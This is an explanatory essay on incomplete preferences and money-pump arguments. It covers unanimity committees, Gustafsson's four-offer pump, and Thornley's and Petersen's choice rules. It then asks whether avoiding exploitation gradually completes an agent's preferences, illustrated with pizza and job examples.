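Wentworth wrote that economists call this the nonexistence of a representative agent, though they usually mean something narrower by the term. In the 1950s William Gorman asked when a population's total demand depends only on prices and total income, not on how that income is divided. He found that this happens only if everyone, rich or poor, would spend an extra dollar in the same way.

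Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked instead when a weighted average of people's utilities has the same mathematical form as the individual utilities. If people consume private goods, this requires utility to be linear in consumption, so logarithmic utilities like Alice's and Bob's don't qualify. But a group can fail this test and still have a utility function. Suppose several people share a reward, and each person's relative risk aversion (a standard measure of how much someone dislikes gambles proportional to their wealth) is constant. If the constants differ between people, the weighted average of their utilities is still a utility function, but its relative risk aversion isn't constant.

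*Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?* (Kirman, 1992) contains a result closer to Wentworth's. Theorems by Hugo Sonnenschein and Gérard Debreu imply that a market of ordinary utility maximizers may choose x over y in one situation and y over x in another. Kirman also gave conditions that prevent this. One is that each person divides their spending between goods in proportions that don't depend on their income, and each person's share of total income never changes.

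Alice and Bob meet half of this condition. At any price, Alice spends two thirds of her income on peppers, and Bob spends one third. If each always had half of the total income, the market would spend half of it on peppers, like one person with utility log p + log m. But their shares of income change with prices, because a rise in the price of mushrooms increases the share of whoever owns more of them. Even where a single utility function fits a market's choices, it may be a poor guide to what people in the market want. Kirman described an example, due to Michael Jerison, in which the representative agent prefers one of two situations and every person in the market prefers the other. A unanimity committee can't have a preference that all its members oppose.

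### Lotteries and beliefs

Leaving money aside, only the order of the pizza ratings has mattered so far. With lotteries, the sizes of the numbers matter too. Suppose that both members maximize expected utility and that the committee has a pepperoni pizza. Someone offers to swap it for a ticket that gives a pizza with both toppings with probability q, and plain cheese otherwise. The ticket is worth 3q to each member, so the pepperoni lover, who rates pepperoni at 2, agrees if q is at least two thirds. If the committee already had the ticket, it would swap it for pepperoni only if q were at most one third, because the mushroom lover rates pepperoni at 1. If q is between one third and two thirds, the committee keeps whichever it has.

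Dubra and colleagues proved a converse, that if preferences over lotteries satisfy the usual axioms apart from completeness, some set of utility functions with vetoes represents them. They assumed that the outcomes form a compact space, which means roughly that a finite selection of outcomes can approximate all the others as closely as one likes. They left open whether the theorem holds for an arbitrary set of outcomes when each lottery has only finitely many possible results. Leonetti (2022) showed in *Expected Multi-Utility Representations of Preferences over Lotteries* that it does if one can number the outcomes 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. For any larger set, some preferences satisfy the axioms but no such committee represents them.

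These theorems don't determine how many members a committee has. Suppose the pizza committee appoints a third member, whose rating for each pizza is the average of the other two members' ratings. She objects only when one of the others does, so nobody outside the committee could detect her. The set of utility functions is unique only if we ignore additions of this kind.

Members may also disagree about facts. In Bewley's theorem, they share one utility function but have different probabilities, and the agent prefers one option to another if its expected utility is higher under every member's probabilities. The person who put the chance of rain between 40 and 60 percent is an example. Two such people will bet against each other on an event only if the lowest probability one gives it is higher than the highest the other gives it. Bewley thought this might explain why people who disagree so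 rarely bet outside casinos and racetracks.

Bewley also considered choices over time. Each option that the agent accepts becomes the new status quo, so a series of surprise offers can't lead it in a circle. Foreseeable offers require planning. In one example, a borrower has an uncertain future income and may later get the chance to buy insurance. If she ignores this possibility when she takes out the loan, the insurance will be worse than no insurance by some of her probabilities when it is offered, and inertia will make her refuse it. If she had planned for the offer, she could have borrowed slightly more and bought a little insurance, which is better by all her probabilities, however unlikely the offer was. So a committee that votes on each offer only as it arrives can be unexploitable without being opportunistic. Bewley proved that inertia is compatible with good planning if new opportunities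 are independent of everything else in the agent's life.

In *A Representation of Partially Ordered Preferences* (1995), Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane allowed members to differ in both their probabilities and their utilities. They had to weaken the continuity axiom, because a committee can violate ordinary continuity even when every member satisfies it. For example, a committee's members might all rate the worst prize 0, the best prize 1 and a middle prize somewhere strictly between, with every number in that range being some member's rating. They all prefer the middle prize to the worst prize. But they don't all prefer it to a lottery that gives even a tiny chance of the best prize and otherwise the worst, because some member rates the middle prize below that lottery.

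With the weaker axiom and some further conditions, they obtained a set of pairs, each with a probability distribution and a utility function. The utilities are almost independent of circumstances, but a prize may be worth slightly more in rain than in sunshine.

When members differ in both beliefs and values, we can no longer add an average member without changing the committee's preferences. Suppose one member thinks rain is 80 percent likely and cares about pepperoni, while the other thinks it is 20 percent likely and cares about mushrooms. If we average their expected utilities, pepperoni gets most of the weight in rain and mushrooms get most of it in sunshine, as if the weather affected how the toppings taste. No ordinary expected utility maximizer corresponds to this average. Seidenfeld and colleagues proved that when two members differ in both beliefs and values, but agree that some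 prize is better than another, no pair of probabilities and utilities other than the members' own respects all the strict preferences they share.

Wentworth's argument covered only choices without uncertainty. He conjectured that a committee of expected utility maximizers, each with its own probabilities, could represent any unexploitable system under uncertainty, but he called the problem wide open. The economists had already solved much of it, but they started from axioms such as independence, while he wanted to start from the absence of exploitation. Most of their theorems also concern preferences at a single moment, so they don't cover hidden state.

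A fairly simple argument shows that such committees can't be exploited. Suppose each member updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule and vetoes any trade that would lower her current expected utility. Then, by her original probabilities, the trades the committee accepts leave her at least as well off on average as refusing them all. So they can't make her worse off in every possible outcome.

The conjecture has a problem in the other direction. The resolute player in the example with the switch and the coin is unexploitable but violates independence. A unanimity committee of expected utility maximizers always satisfies independence, so it can't have her preferences over lotteries. Saving the conjecture would require treating her plans as hidden state or adopting a stricter standard than being unexploitable.

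### Does the agent have parts?

Some readers objected that Wentworth's argument depends mostly on the unanimity rule and very little on the subagents. If the same members decided by majority, they could go in circles, as the company board did. Leonetti showed how little having members implies by itself. Preferences that satisfy independence and treat every option as at least as good as itself can be represented by groups of utility functions, even if they are not transitive or continuous. The agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when every group contains at least one function that gives X at least as much expected utility as Y. If there are three members and the groups are all the possible pairs, this is majority voting.

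A committee can also get complete preferences by changing its decision rule and keeping the same members. Bewley contrasted his theory with one by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler, in which an agent also has a set of probabilities but judges each option by its lowest expected utility. Alice and Bob could similarly judge each option by the lower of their two utilities. Suppose X gives Alice 1 and Bob 3, while Y gives Alice 3 and Bob 2. The lower utility is 1 for X and 2 for Y, so the committee prefers Y. Under the old rule, Bob would veto a move from X to Y.

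Wentworth agreed that how the members interact matters more than the members themselves. He added that a system, such as a market, can follow the unanimity rule without anyone holding a vote.

An agent may contain nothing like a committee, even if a unanimity committee reproduces its choices perfectly. Its preferences may have gaps because it lacks information or the time to compute a ranking. In Leonetti's examples, the same mathematics describes public policy, where many people's interests are at stake, and a single car buyer weighing price, fuel efficiency, safety and style.

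Wentworth thought that evolution might favour real subagents. If a design is made of subagents with vetoes, changing one subagent produces another design of the same kind, which still won't spend resources on trades that return it to where it started. Most changes to other unexploitable designs would introduce some waste. This conjecture assumes that mutations change the subagents' preferences but not their vetoes. A mutation that weakened a veto could introduce waste just as easily.

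Whether the members are real also affects what we can predict. Real members can talk to each other, make bargains and perhaps change the voting rule. If the "members" are only the car buyer's thoughts about safety and style, they can't make bargains with each other.

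## Do money pumps refute incomplete preferences?

Arguments against preferential gaps mostly rely on two short sequences of offers. Let A be the lawyer-clarinettist's job at the law firm and B her place in the orchestra. A+ is the law job with a thousand dollars more a year, and A− is the same job with a thousand dollars less. She prefers A+ to A and A to A−, but has a gap between B and each of the three.

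The souring pump is the pair of swaps that could cost her a thousand dollars a year, first A for B and then B for A−. The sweetening pump is the same except that the second swap gives her A+. Here the danger is in refusing the first swap, because she then keeps A and is never offered A+.

Neither pump is forcing, because her preferences allow her to refuse either swap in the souring pump, and to accept B in the sweetening pump, after which she can't end up with anything worse than A. Gustafsson accepts that a trader would be unwise to rely on the souring pump, because if she stops at B, the trader has only swapped a place in an orchestra for a job at a law firm.

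Gustafsson doesn't count missing A+ as exploitation. He points out that even someone with impeccable preferences must sometimes miss a sure gain if the offers never end. For example, a trader might add a dollar to someone's winnings each time she agrees to continue, but take everything back and charge her a dollar if she never stops. Whenever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. Petersen's stricter standard, opportunism, does count missed gains, but *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* applies it only to finite sequences of choices, where this problem doesn't arise.

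### A pump for cautious people

Gustafsson still argues that making both swaps in the souring pump is irrational, because the agent knowingly pays for what she could have kept for free. He also assumes that an irrational sequence of choices must contain an irrational choice if the agent's beliefs and preferences are in order. People can only make choices one at a time, so forbidding the whole sequence wouldn't help her if every step were acceptable.

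At the second step she chooses between A− and B, and since she has a gap between them, neither choice is irrational. Gustafsson relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, which says that the rationality of a choice depends only on what can still happen. She can no longer have A, so the fact that she once could is a sunk cost. The mistake must therefore have been the first swap, in which she gave up A. Since the rationality of a choice can't depend on what she does afterwards, that swap was a mistake even if she then stays with B.

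This gives him a rule of precaution. Nobody should give up X for a later choice between Y and a worse version of X, unless they prefer Y to that worse version. Someone who follows the rule never enters the souring pump, which might seem to make preferential gaps safe. But Gustafsson then designed a pump that turns this caution against her. She holds A, and the trader makes her four offers in order, stopping as soon as she accepts one:

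1. She keeps the law job but gives up $1,000 a year (A−).
2. She keeps the law job but gives up $2,000 a year (A−−).
3. She swaps the law job for the orchestra (B).
4. She swaps the law job for the orchestra at $1,000 a year less (B−).

If she refuses all four, she keeps A at no cost.

She reasons backwards. At the last offer, she would have a gap between B− and A and might choose either. Refusing the third offer therefore risks leaving her with B− when she could have had B, and can't get her anything she prefers to B, so under the rule of precaution she would accept it. At the second offer, then, she would be choosing between A−− and B. She has a gap there too and might choose either. Refusing the first offer therefore risks leaving her with A−− when she could have had A−, and can't get her anything she prefers to A−. So she accepts the first offer and pays a thousand dollars a year for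 a job she could have kept without paying.

The victim pays because she looks ahead and doesn't trust her own later choices. A short-sighted person would refuse A− and A−− because she prefers A, and would end up with A, B or B−, none of which is worse than what she started with.

The argument needs further assumptions, including that a gap that survives a small loss on one side also survives one on the other, and that rational preferences must be safe in every possible situation, however unlikely. Gustafsson thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on luck. His conclusion therefore differs from a prediction that people with gaps will lose money, since that would depend on how often they meet traders like this one.

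### Should earlier choices matter?

The four-offer pump depends on separability. If turning down B gave her a reason to refuse B−, she would keep A at the last step, and refusing the third offer would no longer be risky.

The economist Mark Machina gave an example in which the past seems to matter. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but she would rather toss a coin than simply pick one. She tosses, Abigail wins, and the mother gives Abigail the treat. If only the remaining possibilities mattered, the mother should want to toss again instead, since she still prefers a toss to simply giving Abigail the treat.

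Gustafsson replies that Abigail getting the treat fairly is a different outcome from Abigail getting it unfairly, so the mother need only consider outcomes. This saves separability by including some history in the outcomes. He has to limit how much history he includes, because otherwise the lawyer-clarinettist could say that "A− when I could have had A" is a different outcome from A−, and a worse one than B. He says we should distinguish two outcomes only if a rational person could care about the difference. He thinks a rational person can care about fairness, but not about having been money-pumped as such. A committee may disagree, since its members might care a good deal about whether their past agreements still count.

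The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz objected instead to the assumption that an irrational sequence must contain an irrational choice. Suppose someone is undecided between two rankings. One puts B above A and A above A−, and the other puts A above A− and A− above B. The first ranking supports swapping A for B, and the second supports swapping B for A−, but both rankings oppose making the two swaps together. Gustafsson answers that the example relies on considering each swap in isolation, and that a ban on making both swaps still gives the person no guidance at any particular moment. That seems less of a problem for a committee, which could adopt a standing rule about sequences.

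Rabinowicz also suggested that people stick to a plan as long as they don't prefer to depart from it. Someone who planned to refuse all four offers would then refuse B− at the end, without acting against any preference. Gustafsson concedes that his argument fails if rationality requires sticking to the plan, but he doesn't see why it would. The person's reason for avoiding B− was that she could have had B, which is no longer available. Choosing B− now may show that she was wrong to refuse B, but he sees nothing irrational in the choice itself.

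Even if he is right, this shows only that she may depart from her plan. Suppose she has, and knows she has, a firm habit of refusing anything worse than what she has already turned down. She can then safely refuse the four offers. Gustafsson's rule of precaution still requires her to pay, because it ignores what she expects herself to do. If she breaks the rule, he can call her irrational, but the trader gets nothing. The coherence argument depends on agents with gaps in their preferences suffering actual losses, so her habit is a sufficient defence against it.

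Separability is also a stronger premise than it looks. *Identifying Subtree Perfectness in Decision Trees* (2012) studies agents whose best plan for a whole sequence of choices always agrees with what they would choose starting afresh at any later point. It finds that, in general, almost no choice rule except maximizing expected utility has this property. Other rules can have it if we restrict the rule or the sequences of choices. Gustafsson could take this as support for expected utility, but anyone who doubts that rational agents must maximize it has a reason to doubt that they must meet this condition.

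### Rules for agents with gaps

The pizza committee votes on each swap as it comes, under what Elliott Thornley calls a myopic veto rule. This makes it safe in the souring pump, because somebody vetoes the first swap. In the sweetening pump, however, the committee misses a gain. Suppose it has a pepperoni pizza, which the pepperoni lover rates at 2 and the mushroom lover at 1. A trader offers to swap it for a mushroom pizza, and then to swap that for a pepperoni pizza and fifty cents. If each dollar is worth one point to each member, the ratings would go from (2, 1) to (1, 2) and then to (2.5, 1.5). Both members would gain half a point overall, but the pepperoni lover vetoes the first swap. She would do so even if she looked ahead, because the mushroom lover would veto the second.

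In *Why Not Subagents*, John Wentworth, who proposed the committee model, and David Lorell inferred from cases like this that systems with incomplete preferences will tend to make contracts that complete those preferences. Thornley objected that they had considered only one decision rule.

His own policy, which the fruit trader used earlier, is never to choose anything worse than an option one has already turned down. This policy works in the souring pump. If the lawyer-clarinettist has given up A, she won't take A−, so she ends up with A or B.

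Thornley gave a short proof that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences. Suppose the agent prefers X to Y, and can either take X now or go on to a choice between Y and Z. If it goes on, the policy forbids Y, so it has to take Z. This is against its preferences only if it prefers Y to Z. But since it prefers X to Y, it would then also prefer X to Z. Both results of going on would be worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X. The same reasoning works for longer sequences.

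The proof assumes that strict preference is transitive. Without transitivity, an agent could prefer X to Y and Y to Z but have a gap between X and Z. It might turn down X because it expects to end up with Z. The policy then forbids Y, so the agent takes Z even though it prefers Y.

The agent must also know which choices it will face and be able to reason backwards from them. Suppose the lawyer-clarinettist joins the orchestra, it unexpectedly goes bankrupt, and her only options are now A− and unemployment. Both are worse than the job she turned down, so the policy, taken literally, forbids both. A sensible version would have to make an exception when nothing better is left.

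Thornley claimed that his policy makes an agent immune to every money pump against completeness. That seems too strong if we also count missed gains. At the first step of the sweetening pump, the agent hasn't turned anything down yet, so the policy allows her to keep A and miss A+. In the four-offer pump, the policy removes the pressure to pay. She would never accept A−− after refusing A−, or B− after refusing B, so refusing the first offer leads to A or B, neither of which is worse than A−. But the policy still allows her to pay if she expects to end up with B and has a gap between B and A−.

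She needs a rule that makes her look ahead as well as back, which is roughly what Thornley's Caprice Rule does. It lets her choose any available plan on a whim and carry it out, as long as no other available plan leads to something she prefers. In the sweetening pump, she can't plan to keep A, because she could have A+. She has to accept B, and may then keep it or swap it for A+. In the four-offer pump, she can't plan to pay, because she could keep A for nothing.

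An agent's incomplete preferences can be pictured as a committee with one member for each completion of them. When results are certain, a plan satisfies the Caprice Rule exactly when at least one member ranks its result at the top. The veto rule treats disagreement very differently, because it lets any one member block a swap.

### Carrying out a plan

An agent can also avoid both pumps through McClennen's resolute choice, which means picking the plan it likes best at the start and carrying it out. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) notes that an agent who can do this always achieves an undominated strategy, but questions whether people are psychologically able to. It treats a person as a series of selves, each making one decision, and proposes that they cooperate. An earlier self might rule out some of the later selves' options, or a later self might partly follow an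 earlier one's recommendations.

Gustafsson considers several ways of being resolute and rejects them all. Someone who sticks to a plan while preferring to abandon it chooses against her own preferences. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she escapes the pump only by giving up the preferences she was supposed to defend. If adopting the plan makes her unable to depart from it, she has used an option that wasn't in the original problem, and a trader could design a problem where that option is too expensive. If she likes keeping to her plans, Gustafsson thinks she is giving weight to a past decision whose reasons may no longer apply.

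These objections are strongest against cyclic preferences, where avoiding a loss can mean refusing something the agent strictly prefers. A person with a gap doesn't have this problem in either of the two pumps. If she planned to join the orchestra, she doesn't prefer A− when the trader offers it, so she can stick to the plan without refusing anything she prefers. She only needs a way to choose between options she can't rank, and a past plan seems at least as good as a coin.

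### Dynamic Strong Maximality

The most developed rule of this kind is Petersen's Dynamic Strong Maximality. It builds on what Bradley called Strong Maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Under Strong Maximality, the agent first eliminates every option that is worse than some other option. It then eliminates any remaining option that it considers exactly as good as an eliminated one, and repeats this step until it can eliminate no more. Bradley showed that this always leaves at least one option exactly when the agent's preferences are strongly acyclic, meaning that they have no loop containing a strict preference.

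Petersen applies this to whole plans and adds a tie-breaker. At each point, the agent considers only the plans that Strong Maximality still allows and avoids any that was worse than another plan available earlier. In the souring pump, A− and B are both acceptable at the second step, but A− was worse than A at the start, so the agent stays with B. The tie-breaker applies only to plans that are acceptable now, so it never makes the agent act against a preference. After the orchestra's bankruptcy, A− is the only acceptable option left, so the lawyer-clarinettist can take it.

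Petersen's first six propositions cover agents who plan in different ways. A myopic agent considers each choice in isolation. At every step, a naive agent looks for the best plan from that point on, without asking whether it will later change its mind. A sophisticated agent predicts its own later choices and reasons backwards. When it can't predict a choice because of a tie or a gap, it solves the rest of the problem separately for each possible choice and compares the solutions. Petersen takes this method from Rabinowicz.

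| Proposition | Agent and rule | Uncertainty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, with Strong Maximality | None | Nobody can force it into a sure loss |
| 2 | Naive, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | None | It keeps to plans that were acceptable at the start |
| 3 | Naive, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | The probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it | The same |
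| 4 | Sophisticated, with Strong Maximality | None | It may miss a sure gain or accept a sure loss |
| 5 | Sophisticated, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | None | It reaches a result that Strong Maximality allows |
| 6 | Sophisticated, with Dynamic Strong Maximality | Any that the framework covers | It keeps to the acceptable plans among those it can carry out |

These results all require strong acyclicity but not transitivity. All except the first concern agents that can see what choices lie ahead.

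The negative result, Proposition 4, shows why looking ahead isn't enough. Suppose the earlier agent, which prefers X to Y and Y to Z but has a gap between X and Z, can either take Z now or choose between X and Y later. It predicts that it would choose X later, so it compares Z only with X. Because it has a gap between them, it may take Z, even though it could have had Y, which it prefers to Z. It misses this because it ruled out Y before comparing anything with Z. A naive agent using Strong Maximality compares all three at the start and finds that only X is acceptable.

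The condition in Proposition 3 fails in some unusual problems where somebody predicts the agent's behaviour. In one version of Newcomb's problem, for instance, a predictor decides whether to put money in a transparent box based on what it expects the agent to do on seeing the money. A naive agent may then adopt a plan that it won't carry out. Agents with complete preferences have the same difficulty, so incompleteness isn't the cause. Proposition 6 covers such cases because a sophisticated agent considers only the plans it will follow.

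Petersen states no separate proposition for resolute agents. They choose an acceptable plan at the start and carry it out whatever happens, so Petersen considered a formal proof unnecessary.

Petersen's framework for uncertainty represents the agent by a set of utility functions but only one set of probabilities, to keep the analysis simple. The results therefore cover committees whose members want different things, but not committees whose members also disagree about the facts. They also assume that the agent's preferences between final outcomes stay the same and that the number of possible plans is finite.

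In a talk to economists at Oxford, Petersen (2024) stressed that backward induction with the ordinary rule of avoiding dominated options doesn't guarantee consistent behaviour over time, even if the agent's incomplete preferences are acyclic, but that a different rule does. The journal Theory and Decision has since accepted Petersen's paper on the subject, *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*.

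Gustafsson could still object that the tie-breaker violates separability, since it refers to plans that are no longer available. But the propositions show only that an agent can use this rule, keep its gaps when choosing a plan, and never knowingly accept a sure loss, not that every rational agent must use it. This refutes the claim that incomplete preferences inevitably lead to dominated strategies, though it leaves open whether the agent will come to behave as if it had no gaps.

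### Gambles between incomparable prizes

So far the prizes have been certain. If the agent has to choose between gambles, a gap can cause trouble even in a single choice.

Suppose somebody offers the pizza committee one of two tickets. A coin toss decides the prize, and the numbers in brackets are the pepperoni lover's rating and the mushroom lover's:

| Ticket | Heads | Tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
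| Plain | Pepperoni (2, 1) | Mushroom (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) |
| Sweetened | Mushroom and 50 cents (1.5, 2.5) | Pepperoni and 50 cents (2.5, 1.5) | (2, 2) |

Both members expect half a point more from the sweetened ticket, so the committee chooses it unanimously. Any committee of expected utility maximizers who all like money would do the same, because however a member scores the two pizzas, adding fifty cents to each raises her average score.

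However the coin lands, though, one member will wish the committee had chosen the plain ticket. After heads, the pepperoni lover has a mushroom pizza and fifty cents, worth 1.5 to her, when she could have had pepperoni, worth 2. After tails, the mushroom lover likewise has a pepperoni pizza and fifty cents when she could have had mushroom. So the committee prefers the sweetened ticket even though it knows it won't prefer the prize it gets to the one the plain ticket would have given it.

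Philosophers call this opaque sweetening, because the agent can't see which prize it is choosing to sweeten. Caspar Hare's *Take the Sugar* (2010) recommends the sweetened option. It offers the same chances of the same prizes, with a little extra whatever happens. But Hare also took seriously an argument for the other side. You know that if you found out how the coin had landed, you would have no preference between the two prizes. It seems odd to insist on a preference that you know you would lose if you were better informed.

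Those who find this convincing may adopt what Ryan Doody called the Never Worse Principle, according to which you shouldn't prefer one option to another if the second never turns out worse. Doody argued that if any plausible theory for agents with incomplete preferences includes this principle, it must violate transitivity.

We can see the conflict by adding a third ticket, which pays pepperoni plus fifty cents on heads and mushroom plus fifty cents on tails. This ticket is better than the plain one however the coin lands. It also offers the same prizes as the sweetened ticket, with the same probabilities, so those two seem equally good. If they are, then by transitivity the sweetened ticket is better than the plain one. But under the Never Worse Principle, you shouldn't prefer it.

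Francis and Gustafsson side with Hare in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. They defend stochastic dominance, the principle that if two gambles have matching probabilities but the first has better prizes by your lights, you must prefer the first. They reject the rival view that you needn't disprefer a gamble guaranteed not to give you an outcome you disprefer. They also try to rebut the usual support for that view, which is either the argument about full information or the idea that final outcomes are what ultimately matter.

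The committee suggests one reason to doubt the argument about full information. Once the coin has landed, one member will object to the sweetened ticket, but which one depends on how it lands. Before the toss, neither member knows whether she will object, and each expects to gain. So even though they are certain to disagree later, that isn't evidence that either is making a mistake now.

Money pumps don't settle this dispute. Someone who follows the Never Worse Principle could swap the third ticket for the sweetened one, which she thinks equally good, and then swap that for the plain one, which she doesn't think worse. If she then paid ten cents to get the third ticket back, she would be ten cents poorer with the ticket she started with. But the pump isn't forcing, since she could have refused the second swap. Her preferences are strongly acyclic, so if we treat each ticket as a prize in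 its own right, Petersen's rule lets her turn down the sweetened ticket in a straight choice and still avoid trading in a circle. Petersen's own treatment of uncertainty wouldn't allow her preferences, though, because there the agent prefers whatever all its utility functions rank higher.

A committee can even prefer a gamble when it doesn't prefer any of the possible prizes to what it would give up. Suppose it has a plain cheese pizza and $1.20, which both members rate at 1.2 in total. Both would swap this for the plain ticket, which they rate at 1.5 on average. But the mushroom lover would veto a swap for the pepperoni pizza, which she rates at 1, and the pepperoni lover would veto a swap for the mushroom pizza. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proposes a principle that forbids such preferences: one gamble is better than another only if at least one possible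 prize of the first is better than at least one possible prize of the second. The paper shows that this principle conflicts with independence for agents with incomplete preferences.

The pizza committee satisfies independence, so it has to reject the principle. Its members swap the cheese pizza and the $1.20 for the ticket. After the coin lands, one member wants to swap back, but the other vetoes it.

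## Does avoiding money pumps gradually complete an agent's preferences?

Under the rules that let an agent keep gaps in its preferences and still avoid losses, each option the agent turns down restricts what it may choose later. If enough restrictions build up, the agent may end up choosing as if it had a single utility function. Avoiding money pumps would then have gradually completed its preferences. Philosophers call this process trammelling.

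Suppose the lawyer-clarinettist follows Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than what she has already turned down. She turns down the law job (A) for the orchestra (B). Later, someone offers to swap B for the law job at a thousand dollars less (A−). Before she turned down A, she might have chosen either B or A−. Now the policy forbids A−, so she keeps B however often she gets the offer. Anyone who watched only these later choices would conclude that she prefers B to A−.

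Suppose there is also an orchestra job that pays a thousand dollars less (B−), and she can't rank any law job against any orchestra job. Once she turns down A, the policy forbids A−, so she must choose B or B− over it. If she later chooses A over B, she has turned down B as well, so the policy also forbids B−, and she must choose A over it. But she can still choose either A or B, however often she faces that choice, because no job on the list is better than either.

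According to Thornley's general condition, the agent will act as if its preferences were complete once it has turned down, for every pair of options with a gap between them, something it prefers to one of the two. He thought this might take a very long time or never happen, and with these four jobs it never does.

### When the agent knows what is coming

*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* answers the worry for agents that know which choices lie ahead, in a part that Petersen wrote with Eric Chen. Petersen and Chen rely on Bradley's distinction between what an agent's preferences permit, what they require and what the agent chooses. Petersen counts something as trammelling only if repeated choice shrinks the set of permitted options, so picking one of several permitted options doesn't count.

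From the start of the souring pump, Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, excludes A− as a final outcome. If the lawyer-clarinettist takes B, she will certainly refuse A− at the next step, but taking B doesn't cause the refusal.

Petersen and Chen accept that once an agent has started on a course of action, one completion of its preferences may predict everything else it does. They compare it to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking towards the water, anyone can predict where it will end up. But it chose the water arbitrarily, and it might choose the hay next time.

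Petersen and Chen argue that the problem doesn't return when the agent finishes one set of choices and meets another, provided the agent thought this might happen. In that case, they say, its plan already covers the new choices, because a plan specifies what to do in every contingency. Their argument is conceptual, without a formal proof, and it doesn't apply to choices the agent never imagined.

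### Choices nobody expected

Suppose the lawyer-clarinettist chooses between A and B, believes the choice is final and takes B. She then learns that she can swap.

If the swap would give her A, she may accept or refuse it, since both jobs were acceptable at the start and still are. Petersen's Proposition 7 generalizes this. If there are no chance events and the unexpected choices bring no new options, the agent's choice remains as arbitrary as it was. The proof uses the fact that an option acceptable among many remains acceptable when some of the others disappear.

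The answer is different if the swap would give her A−. The choice between B and A− is open when considered alone, but A− is worse than A, which she knew she could have had. Petersen therefore extends the rule to treat the original and unexpected choices as a single problem, and the extended rule requires her to keep B. This is real trammelling, because she must choose B despite having a gap between B and A−.

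Even the extended rule can't prevent every regret. If she had kept A, she might have learned too late that the orchestra would have led to the law job at a thousand dollars more. Someone who considered A and B exactly equal could have made the same mistake, so the cause is her ignorance, not her gaps. Intransitive preferences cause a further problem. An agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z, but has a gap between X and Z, may take Z over X and then discover that it can swap Z for Y. Even after swapping, it would have less than the X it gave up. With transitive preferences it would never have taken Z. An earlier version of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* included a separate proposition that transitivity is enough to keep the agent opportunistic as it discovers new options in this way, and the remaining results assume transitivity.

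According to Proposition 8, a choice between options that the agent can't compare with one another always stays open if none of them is worse than any other option the agent has preferences about. The extended rule forbids an option only when the agent could have had something better, so it never forbids these.

Proposition 9 gives a minimum number of such options. It assumes that comparability is transitive, so that if the agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The options then fall into classes, and the agent can rank two options exactly when they are in the same class. The best option in each class meets the condition in Proposition 8, so the agent's choice stays arbitrary among at least as many options as there are classes.

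### An example with two classes

Suppose there are law jobs at $80,000, $90,000 and $100,000 a year, and orchestra jobs at $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000. The lawyer-clarinettist prefers higher pay within each profession but can't rank any law job against any orchestra job. Her preferences therefore have two classes and nine gaps. She now faces four choices and expects each to be the last.

| Choice | She takes | Newly forbidden |
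|---|---|---|
| Law at $90,000 or orchestra at $50,000 | Orchestra | Law at $80,000 |
| Orchestra at $50,000 or law at $100,000 | Law | Orchestra at $40,000 |
| Law at $100,000 or orchestra at $60,000 | Orchestra | Law at $90,000 |
| Orchestra at $60,000 or law at $100,000 | Law | Orchestra at $50,000 |

Only the best-paid job in each profession is left. She can switch between those two for the rest of her life without breaking the rule.

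So her preferences never become complete, but they can come close. The theorem guarantees that one of the nine gaps will survive. With ten salaries in each profession, it would guarantee only one gap out of a hundred. How much this matters depends on which gaps one cares about. An agent that can usually get the best option of each kind will mostly face choices where the gap survives. Petersen thinks one has to look at the particular preferences and choices to tell whether trammelling will close a gap that matters.

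The assumptions are also fairly strong. Each class must have a best option. If an employer can always add another dollar, no particular pair of jobs is safe, although she always still has a choice between jobs at least as good as any she has turned down. Transitive comparability fails for the pizza committee, which prefers pepperoni and mushroom each to plain cheese but can't compare them with each other, so Proposition 9 doesn't apply. Proposition 8 does, but it guarantees nothing, because the pizza with both toppings is better than the others. The results also leave out unexpected choices that involve chance events. Petersen expected these to make little difference but didn't prove it.

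In the 2024 Oxford talk, Petersen described the result as an upper bound on how far the rule can make an agent's behaviour fit a complete preference relation. The abstract of *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom* on PhilPeople describes a search for the most permissive choice rule for agents with incomplete but transitive preferences. A more permissive rule should leave more of the agent's choices open.

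### Wentworth's objection

In the discussion below *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, John Wentworth argued that the reply for known choices only moves the trammelling to the first moment. The agent somehow picks one of the permitted plans and from then on behaves as if it had complete preferences that favour that plan. Nobody can predict which plan it will pick, but he didn't see why that should matter, because everyone would still call it trammelling if an agent's preferences slowly became complete in an unpredictable direction.

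Petersen answered that choosing B from a set containing A, B and an improved version of A doesn't reveal a preference for B, because the agent might choose the improved A if offered the same set again. It doesn't reveal indifference either, because a small improvement to B might not settle the choice.

One of Petersen's examples involves two choices in a row, and the pizza committee can illustrate it. The committee first chooses between a pepperoni pizza and a mushroom pizza with fifty cents. It then chooses between a pepperoni pizza with fifty cents and a mushroom pizza, and it keeps whatever it chose both times. If a dollar is worth one point to each member and ratings add up, the possible results are:

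| First choice | Second choice | Pepperoni lover's total | Mushroom lover's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pepperoni | Pepperoni and 50 cents | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Pepperoni | Mushroom | 3 | 3 |
| Mushroom and 50 cents | Pepperoni and 50 cents | 4 | 4 |
| Mushroom and 50 cents | Mushroom | 2.5 | 4.5 |

If the committee knows about both choices in advance, the rule forbids only the second row, which is worse for both members than the third. No single completion permits all of the other three rows. It would have to rank pepperoni equal to mushroom plus fifty cents, and mushroom equal to pepperoni plus fifty cents, so pepperoni would be both better and worse than mushroom. Anyone who assumes the committee has complete preferences will therefore wrongly rule out something it might do.

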